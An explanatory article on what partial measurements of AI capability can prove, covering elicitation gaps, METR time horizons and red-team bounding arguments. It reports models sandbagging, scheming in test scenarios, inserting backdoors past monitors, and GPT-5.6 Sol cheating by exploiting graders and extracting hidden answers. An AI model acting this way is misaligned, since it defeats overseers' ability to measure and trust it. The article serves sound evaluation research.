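# One-Sided Bounds on AI Risk: What Partial Measurements Can and Cannot Rule Out

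## Upper bounds, lower bounds and what each can prove

A one-sided bound is a statement that a quantity is at least, or at most, some value. Engineers and regulators use such bounds when they cannot measure something exactly but know in which direction their measurement errs. People who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are often in that position. They cannot measure exactly how good a model is at breaking into computer networks, or how often it would do harm across millions of conversations, but they can sometimes get a number and a reason to think that the true value lies on one side of it.

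Suppose a diver's deepest recorded dive is 40 metres. Then 40 metres is a *lower bound* on how deep the diver can go, a value that the true quantity equals or exceeds, given stated assumptions. Here the assumptions are that the depth gauge works and that the diver is still as fit as on the day of that dive. An *upper bound* is a value that the true quantity does not exceed, given stated assumptions. The logbook cannot provide one, because the diver may never have tried to go deeper. But if a 50-metre safety line always ties the diver to a boat at the surface, then 50 metres is an upper bound on any dive the diver makes. An instructor who has watched the diver and guesses "about 45 metres" is giving an *estimate*, a best guess that may be too high or too low.

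*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" in a different sense, to mean the best an AI agent can achieve when testers give it ample resources and remove incidental obstacles. But the best performance testers have seen is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, because it may be able to do better.

### The four cases

Answering a safety question usually means comparing a true quantity, *q*, with a danger threshold, *T*. If a harbour authority wants to know whether a diver could reach an old sea mine 60 metres down, *q* is the greatest depth the diver can reach and *T* is 60 metres. A lower bound *L* guarantees that *q* ≥ *L*, and an upper bound *U* guarantees that *q* ≤ *U*. Either bound can be above or below *T*.

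| Bound | The diver | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound at or above the threshold (*L* ≥ *T*) | Has already dived to 70 m | Proof of danger: the diver can reach the mine |
| Upper bound below the threshold (*U* < *T*) | Never dives without a 50 m line | Proof of safety on this measure: the diver cannot reach the mine |
| Lower bound below the threshold (*L* < *T*) | Deepest recorded dive is 40 m | Nothing |
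| Upper bound at or above the threshold (*U* ≥ *T*) | Never dives without an 80 m line | Nothing |

Each proof takes one step, either *q* ≥ *L* ≥ *T* or *q* ≤ *U* < *T*. A 40-metre logbook or an 80-metre line allows neither proof, because true depths of 45 and 75 metres both fit what the authority knows. The words "on this measure" also matter, because a short line keeps this diver away from the mine but does not stop a ship from dragging its anchor across it.

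The basic misuse of one-sided bounds is to treat a bound as proof in one of the two cases where it proves nothing. Reading an 80-metre line as proof of danger wastes effort on a diver who may be safe. Chemical regulators have a routine that avoids this mistake. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019), assessors start with deliberately pessimistic values. If even those give a low risk, they can drop that route of exposure. If the result exceeds the screening value, they typically send it on for closer study rather than concluding that anyone is in danger.

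Treating a lower bound that falls below the danger threshold as proof of safety is the worse mistake, and AI testing invites it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure at AI developers. Staff think of ways a model could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and take some protective action if it succeeds. If it fails, they implicitly infer that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. But a failed attempt only leaves the lower bound where it was, below the threshold. Inferring an upper bound from the failure requires further premises, and Barnett and Thiergart object that developers seldom state them.

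### How strong a bound is

Every bound needs assumptions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general formula as "assumptions + data → conclusions". Econometrics, Manski's field, has a developed theory of bounds called partial identification. Bounds differ considerably in how strong their assumptions must be, and it helps to separate three levels.

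A deductive bound follows from its premises by logic or arithmetic, so it can be wrong only if a premise is wrong. The safety line gives one. Missing records give another, which Manski uses as a standard example. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and lose the logs of 100 runs. The model did something harmful in 90 of the 900 runs they can read. The harmful share of all 1,000 runs is therefore at least 9% (90 runs), if no lost run was harmful, and at most 19% (190 runs), if every lost run was.

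If the danger threshold is 15%, the lower bound is below it and the upper bound is above it, so the data prove neither danger nor safety. A tester could assume that the lost runs were like the others, which gives an estimate of exactly 10%, under the threshold. That assumption might be true, but the logs might also have gone missing when the model did something unusual. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make those conclusions less believable.

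A statistical bound, or confidence bound, is calculated from a sample by a procedure that gives a correct bound in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. That percentage describes the procedure, so someone who uses a 95% procedure many times will get a wrong bound about one time in twenty, even if every assumption holds, and won't be able to tell which one is wrong. More data tighten a confidence bound, but they reduce only sampling error. If the testers above ran the model 100,000 times and lost a tenth of the logs, the gap between their two bounds would still be ten percentage points. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems such as the missing logs, which only better data or stronger assumptions can reduce.

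A judgemental bound depends on someone judging that an assumption is pessimistic enough, or "conservative". EPA's *Exposure Assessment and Risk Descriptors* (2015) describes a "bounding estimate", which overestimates exposure on purpose so that the assessor can state that the risk is "not greater than" some figure. An assessor might suppose that everyone in a town drinks the most polluted water on record at the highest rate anyone could manage. This is a real bound if the assessor knows what those limits are, and otherwise it is just a high guess. The agency distinguishes it from a "high end" estimate, which is meant to be realistic for people above about the 90th percentile of risk. Some of those people will exceed the high end estimate, so only the bounding estimate can support a claim of safety for everyone.

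Forecasts are partly statistical and partly a matter of judgement. A contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* thinks strict guarantees about a model's behaviour are out of reach ("evals" are tests of AI models). They would settle for predicting a range of capability and acting when the 95% upper end crosses a set level. This rule is workable, but the 95% figure is only as reliable as the forecaster's judgement of what is likely.

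In practice, one argument often mixes all three strengths. A tester may correctly compute a 95% confidence bound on a set of test tasks, then apply it to the outside world by arguing that conditions there are similar. The result is a judgemental bound, even if it is still reported with 95% confidence.

### Three links from an observation to a risk

The harbour authority has a logbook or a length of line, but it cares about an explosion. Getting from one to the other takes three inferences: from the observation to the quantity it measures, from test conditions to real use, and from that quantity to the harm. A bound has to hold across all three, and the premise that carries it across each step is a *linking assumption*. Researchers in educational testing have long dealt with this problem. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes the field's leading theorist of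 validity, Michael Kane: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds adds that even well-supported links may fail to form a chain. For example, one study tests a bare model and another tests a product built on it. Both use the phrase "legal tasks", so it is easy to miss that the first result was never a premise for the second.

Testers observe a score, but they want to know the model's *capability*, meaning what it is able to do. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, stress that a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what being capable at a task means, although reports often present it as a direct measurement. A model that solves a problem is able to solve it, unless it had met the answer in training or the grader made a mistake. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the way the model was tested may have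 caused the failure.

*Elicitation* means bringing out a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails when a tester simply asks it a question may succeed once it can run code and check its own answer. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance testers obtained and the best the model could give, and testers do not know its size. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim only about the configuration tested. ARC Evals (2024), the testing group that became METR, argues that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, and that many people will try different approaches on a widely released model.

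A model may also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on a test, for example to appear safer than it is. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues formally that this makes behavioural evidence one-sided. A model that can draw every distinction its examiner draws can choose to answer as a cruder model would. But a model that cannot tell two inputs apart has to answer both in the same way, and an examiner who tries both will notice. Mahran concludes that behaviour alone can show that a model draws a distinction, but can show that it lacks one only if the model cooperates.

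Two sources appear to disagree about whether evaluations can establish upper bounds. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has been good enough. The conflict is partly verbal. Redwood Research's definition describes what an evaluation is for, and most of its article examines the assumptions that would have to be true for one to succeed. Whether those assumptions are ever true is a real, empirical disagreement.

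*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides the step from test conditions to real use into generalization, to more cases of the kind tested, and extrapolation, to cases of another kind. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. It will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but the tasks of a real attack do not come from that set. Outside the test, a model may be able to use approaches that the testers never tried, in which case its test score is too low. However, *Open-World Evaluations* points out that benchmark tasks tend to resemble the tasks that suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, so benchmarks can also overstate what a model does elsewhere. Even a lower bound from a test may therefore not hold in real use.

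Proxy tasks need a different assumption for each kind of bound. Failure at the proxy shows that the model cannot do the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is *necessary* for that task. Success at the proxy shows that the model is dangerous only if that success is *sufficient* for the dangerous task. An easy component of an attack may well be necessary but will rarely be sufficient. A full rehearsal of one particular attack is close to sufficient but not necessary, since an attacker could choose a different attack.

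Finally, the quantity has to connect to a *risk metric*, the harmful outcome stated as a number. Redwood Research's example is the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The risk can be written as *R* = *f*(*q*), with everything else held fixed. If *f* never falls as *q* rises, then *q* ≤ *U* gives *R* ≤ *f*(*U*), so an upper bound on the quantity gives an upper bound on the risk. If *f* rises and then falls, this inference can fail, because the risk may be highest at some value below *U*. If the harm is the diver drowning, for example, a diver of middling skill may be the most likely to drown, because a beginner stays near the surface and an expert knows when to turn back. Proving that the diver is no expert would then not rule out the highest risk. Similarly, an AI agent of middling skill could pose the most risk if a weaker one would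 fail to open the company's database and a stronger one would notice that it was about to delete the wrong records.

Assessors often accept this assumption without testing it. The EPA's guidance on risk descriptors does state it, noting that high exposure does not necessarily bring high risk but assuming a "moderate or highly positive correlation" between the two. A correlation is enough for an estimate, but an upper bound requires that no exposure below the cap carries a greater risk than the cap itself.

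### Capability, propensity and safety cases

Risk also depends on a model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Redwood Research admits that it cannot draw a precise line between the two, but even the rough distinction affects what a bound can prove. Harm usually requires both ability and inclination, so an upper bound on ability limits the harm whatever the inclination. A lower bound on ability above the threshold proves that the model *could* do the harm. That is nearly enough to establish a risk of misuse, since a malicious user supplies the inclination. If the worry is that the model will act harmfully on its own account, its propensity is still an open question, and tests of propensity are one-sided too. Testers can put a model in a "honeypot", a situation where it seems able to do harm unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart note that bad behaviour there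 demonstrates a problem, while good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety, because the model may have recognised the test.

Developers bring these pieces together in a *safety case*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. It consists of claims (for example, that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack), evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. The practice comes from fields like aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build to a specification and much of the argument can be deductive. AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, so their arguments rely more on statistics and on comparison with existing systems.

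A safety case can tolerate some error in its bounds if it leaves a *safety margin*, a gap between the measured value and the dangerous one. Redwood Research accepts imperfect elicitation if there is such a margin. But the margin must be at least as large as the error it covers, so someone has to put an upper bound on that error. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, with a justification for each, and halt development where the justifications are inadequate.

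## Demonstrated capability as a lower bound

A completed task gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure shows only that the model did not complete the task under one set-up, with a particular prompt, collection of tools, and limit on attempts and on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). If *q* is the best average score the model could reach under any set-up, and *L* is the best it reached under the set-ups that testers tried, the elicitation gap is *q* − *L*. Trying another set-up can raise *L* but never lower it, and *L* cannot exceed *q*.

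Nobody can test a model in every possible set-up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes an ordinary evaluation. Staff use a small set of practice tasks to pick a *scaffold* (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps). They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Testing every combination of just ten prompts, ten sets of tools and ten budgets this way would take about a million runs, and would still leave out other prompts and any further training.

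### How large the elicitation gap can be

In the best-known example, from hacking, testers using the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2 first recorded OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploiting 5% of a set of buffer overflows (bugs that let a program write outside the memory it should use). Barnett and Thiergart recount that the same model exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt, and all of them when it had several, with a new scaffold from Project Naptime, run by Google's Project Zero security team. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 50%, the model would have looked safe by a wide margin until the scaffold changed.

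Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap remains. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one 2026 model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a tester could not have found that result simply by spending more on the standard scaffold.

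Some changes of scaffold make little difference. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, but the differences were modest, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 went up under Inspect. Swapping one competent general-purpose scaffold for another may change little, while supplying something a model badly lacks may change a lot. A tester who has seen only small effects from changing scaffolds therefore still can't rule out a large effect from the next change.

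### Whether testers can bound the gap

Barnett and Thiergart think that tests cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, at least while testing means observing behaviour. One of their reasons is that models learn during a task. A model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack may look safe, yet pick up the missing skill from a manual or from its own failed attempts. A common proposal is to train the model on the dangerous task to bring out whatever ability it has. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply examples, such as known software vulnerabilities. But nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

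They are less pessimistic about misuse than about a model acting on its own. For misuse, *q* only has to cover the set-ups that human attackers could find, so testers who were better than any attacker could in principle cover them. Such testers would be a kind of *bounding adversary*, a stand-in at least as dangerous as what it replaces. A model pursuing its own ends, however, might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

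Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, has answered a similar objection with the rule described earlier, of acting when the 95% upper end of a predicted range crosses a set level. Testers would get the range by studying elicitation itself. They would record the money and labor they had used (Hobbhahn suggests figures like $1 million and ten person-years), then predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times the effort would achieve, allowing for better future techniques. They would also check how wrong their past predictions had been and widen the range accordingly.

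This research programme is reasonable, but the hacking example is a problem for it. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% because someone thought of a better scaffold, and a trend fitted to spending on the old scaffold would probably have missed that. Testers could include such jumps in the record and estimate how often they happen, but the upper limit would then depend on the next jump resembling a small number of past ones. A sceptic in the same discussion complained that the final probability would amount to experts' intuition. Another participant replied, roughly, that finding no reliable trends in capabilities would also be informative, because it would give developers a reason to be more cautious. Barnett and Thiergart's claim still holds in its strict form, since Hobbhahn's limit would rest on judgement and the test results would not prove it.

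### How METR computes a time horizon

A list of completed tasks is a good lower bound on a model's capability, but it makes models hard to compare because two models may complete different tasks. METR therefore summarises performance as a *time horizon*, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's chance of completing it falls below a given level, usually 50%.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's guess where it has no reliable times. It then runs the model and fits a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve is

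$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *β* sets how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve, with *β* at about 0.58. At that value, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model's success rate should fall to 20% only on tasks about 10.7 times as long as its 50% horizon, or roughly 52 hours.

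A model with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in five hours. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria, and results are uneven even on these. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

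Human time is also a less reliable unit than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In that fit, difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changes by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon estimate.

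A time horizon is an estimate, even though the successes used to calculate it are lower bounds. METR publishes a 95% interval with it, calculated by recomputing the horizon on many random resamples of its tasks and runs. The interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks and runs were sampled, but not for the elicitation gap. Its upper end is therefore not an upper bound on what the model can do, since the model could exceed it with a better scaffold.

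### When the test runs out of hard tasks

The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not think the upper end reflected the model's real ability, and explained that its suite had too few long tasks to bound the horizon from above. To pin down the right-hand side of the fitted curve, testers need tasks that the model mostly fails, and for Opus 4.5 many of those would take a person days. The suite then had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the leading models made their progress in 2025.

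In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take humans eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon moved to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The upper end of the interval fell from more than four times the horizon estimate to 2.3 times.

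The improvement did not last. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the new suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solved almost all of its tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR declined to take the specific figure literally and went back to counting solved tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. This count is arguably the better lower bound because it doesn't require a curve, although it still depends on the time estimates being about right. It also shows that "can do" can mean succeeding occasionally or succeeding reliably. An attacker who can check the results and discard the failures may only need occasional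 success, but a company that wants to leave a model unattended needs it to succeed nearly always.

By May 2026, METR could report Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours", since just five of the 228 tasks were that long, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Reporting a lower bound was sensible because, when a model passes nearly every task, the curve fits the data about equally well with a horizon of 20 hours or 200, so only the lower limit means much.

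METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and uses an enlarged suite with far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

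The update also includes more open-ended tasks, which a program cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. According to the same article, OpenAI finds that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Success on that suite may therefore not carry over to ordinary work, even on tasks of the same nominal length.

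### When a success does not count

The argument so far assumes that every pass is real. If a grader wrongly fails correct answers, the score is too low but still a valid lower bound. SWE-bench, a widely used set of 2,294 programming problems, had this fault because a significant number of its problems were underspecified or impossible to solve. Wrongly passing bad answers is a more serious error, because the score may then exceed the model's true capability and no longer be a lower bound.

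METR's January revision lowered the figure for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the bottom of its old 95% interval (4.0 minutes). Anyone who had treated 4.0 minutes as a safe minimum would have been misled. The revision removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise, and thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so faulty grading need not be the main cause here.

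Leaked answers can also make a lower bound unreliable. If a model saw a solution during training, its success may show only that it remembered the solution. METR keeps some tasks private and, when it tests open models, uses only providers that agree not to retain the data.

Cheating has become the most serious problem of the three. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Human reviewers check suspicious runs, which METR finds through keyword searches, other language models and manual inspection. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected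 answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Runs in which the model cheated raise the same problem as the missing logs, because they don't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting them all as failures assumes it never could have, and counting them all as successes assumes it always could have. Dropping them assumes that the tasks it cheated on were like the others, which is doubtful, because dropping them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than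 five years of full-time work.

The figure of 11.3 hours is the closest of the three to a lower bound, and even that needs care. It is still a point estimate, with an interval that goes down to 5 hours, and it assumes that the reviewers caught every cheat. Any that they missed went into the calculation as honest successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result. (The exploits are, of course, a perfectly good lower bound on something else, namely the model's skill at breaking into test environments.)

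### How late the warning comes

If tests give only a lower bound, they will tend to report a dangerous ability after it has arrived. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn this into a formal model. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity. The AI system's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ, and testers report *ŷ*, the highest level at which any test succeeded. Tests for levels above *y*ₜ always fail, by assumption, so *ŷ* can fall short of the truth but never overshoot it. How far short depends on the *test sensitivity* *r*, the rate at which tests pick up each level of danger:

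$$P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If the sensitivity is a constant *k* and the scale extends far enough below *y*ₜ, the average shortfall is about 1/*k*. For a danger threshold *y*\*, the chance that testers have detected the crossing is 1 − exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). This chance is zero at the moment of crossing, when *y*ₜ equals *y*\*. With *k* = 1, it rises to 63% when the system is one level past the threshold and 95% when it is three levels past. Some delay in detection is therefore unavoidable, and only more sensitive tests shorten it.

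When a test suite is saturated, *r* is zero above some level. Once the true level passes that point, *ŷ* stays the same and the shortfall grows by the full amount of any further progress. Testers never detect the crossing if the threshold lies in the untested region. If the tests stop one level above the threshold, the chance of detection stays at 63% however dangerous the system becomes. Real tests should do somewhat better, because a much stronger model will fail easy tests less often, and the formula ignores this. The formula also assumes there are no false successes, so it doesn't cover a case like GPT-5.6 Sol.

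At the current pace, even a moderate underestimate matters. If testers understate a time horizon by a factor of four, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the estimate is about seven months out of date. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for much more severe dangers, which limits how long it can go unnoticed that AI has reached a more dangerous level. They also warn that competition between developers may leave testing with too few resources, or stop people from acting on sound results.

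Developers usually try to get around the delay by testing for a *precursor*, a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one. In the formal model this means placing *y*\* well below the level that matters. With *k* = 1 and a gap of three levels, testers would have a 95% chance of a warning by the time the dangerous ability appeared. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody knows how wide the gap is, or whether there is one. A single improvement in training or elicitation could produce both abilities at the same time, which would reduce the gap and the chance of a warning to zero.

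## When capability testing can give an upper bound

A low test score becomes an upper bound only if someone can show that the model would not do better in real use. Redwood Research has worked out such an argument in detail. A developer specifies a risk metric, constructs a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the risk. In Redwood's example, the risk is that a model inserts backdoors into its developer's code, and the proxy is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert them despite monitoring. A *red team*, people who play attackers, prompts the model to carry out promising attacks. The researchers then use statistics and game theory to make a deliberately pessimistic estimate for the real deployment.

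The upper bound has to come from the elicitation step. Testers cannot recruit the people who will one day misuse a model, and they cannot watch the model behave as it will after release. They replace each with a bounding adversary: a red team stands in for the misusers, and a specially prepared version of the model stands in for the model as it might behave once deployed. If *d* is the score the real adversary would reach on the proxy task, and *e* is the score the stand-in reaches, the developer needs

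$$d \le e$$

Testers can measure *e*, but they also need a reason to believe the inequality, and that reason is quite different for people and for models.

### Bounding what people could do with a model

For human misusers, Redwood Research compares the testers' labour and skill with the misusers'. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the terrorists who act alone, and each contractor is probably more skilled. Barnett and Thiergart, who are less sceptical of testing for misuse than of testing for what a model might do on its own, add that testers may need better access than the public. For example, testers could *fine-tune* (train further) a version of the model that has had no safety training, while ordinary users can reach the model only through a monitored service.

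The comparison holds only at the time of testing, because scaffolds and training methods improve. Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation at intervals. The red team can read the same published research as the attackers, so it should stay ahead of them, and a developer that finds a dangerous improvement can respond while the model is still on its own servers. But a developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back, and anyone can keep a copy and continue training it. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably cannot find a red team that can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

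OpenAI attempted something close to this in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, mainly through reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero. OpenAI then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text.

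"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. It also assumes that this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible, since an attacker who could do so would have little need of gpt-oss.

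OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It never beat o3 on the hacking tests. Fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error, and every model scored 0% in the simulated networks unless it received hints. The team also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and several ways of choosing among candidate actions, but none added more than four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model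 Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even with robust fine-tuning.

The argument therefore has three steps: *d* ≤ *e*, *e* is no higher than roughly o3's score, and o3 is below High. In hacking, the last step had room for error because OpenAI rated its best released models well below High. In biology, there may have been much less room, because OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on the external tests.

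The inequality *d* ≤ *e* is less secure. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no real examples of attacks on previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had improved hacking performance with scaffolds that delegate work to several agents. They also did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They had some evidence that this mattered little, because o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without the same reduction in biology data, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests. An attacker might also have the patience to make many attempts. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone privately searching open-source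 code for flaws, but it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

All these gaps suggest that the true worst case is above *e*. OpenAI obtained a lower bound on the worst case, much higher than ordinary testing would have given, and judged that a realistic attacker could not add much. That judgement was reasonable for August 2025, but it does not cover training methods and scaffolds invented since, which anyone with a copy of the weights can use.

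OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models errs in a more helpful direction. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors, so the competitors' scores understate what an attacker could get from them, and any lead gpt-oss showed was probably overstated. This error supports the company's conclusion that the release would add only a little to the biological capabilities already available to the public.

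### Bounding what a model might hold back

In deployment, a model will receive inputs that no tester tried, and some may bring out abilities it did not show in testing. To put an upper bound on these abilities, a developer needs a version of the model that performs at least as well on the test as the original ever would in deployment. The easiest candidate to produce is a *helpful-only* model, one trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research argues that prompting such a model will be enough if its reasons for underperforming apply across many tasks. For example, if helpful-only training includes some dangerous tasks, a general aversion to causing harm would show up often, and the training would probably remove it.

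A model could sandbag only on the few tests that decide whether its developer will release it. A developer that relies on prompting therefore has to argue separately that sandbagging is unlikely. The article suggests three kinds of evidence for this: the model is unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as an honest model usually does. When the article was written, its Redwood Research author thought that models were barely able to do the reasoning sandbagging requires. That view is now outdated. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites research in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation, lowered their performance to match weaker systems, and schemed in specially constructed scenarios.

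If the developer cannot rule out sandbagging, it can train the model on the dangerous kind of task and then measure the model's performance. The claim that this yields an upper bound rests on four premises, each of which can fail: the developer has listed the plausible ways the model might underperform; any of these that would appear in the test would also appear in training; the training signal penalizes them; and penalizing them eliminates them.

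Redwood Research's list of ways to underperform includes sandbagging, aversion to harm and imitation of people. For instance, a model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity may write what a human would write in reply, instead of working out how to fool the detector. The list could be incomplete, in which case nobody will check whether training covers the missing item. Redwood Research's partial answer is that if the test and the deployment look much alike to the model, only a little information separates poor performance in one from good performance in the other, so a little training might fix the underperformance whatever its cause. It offers this as a plausible guess about how training works.

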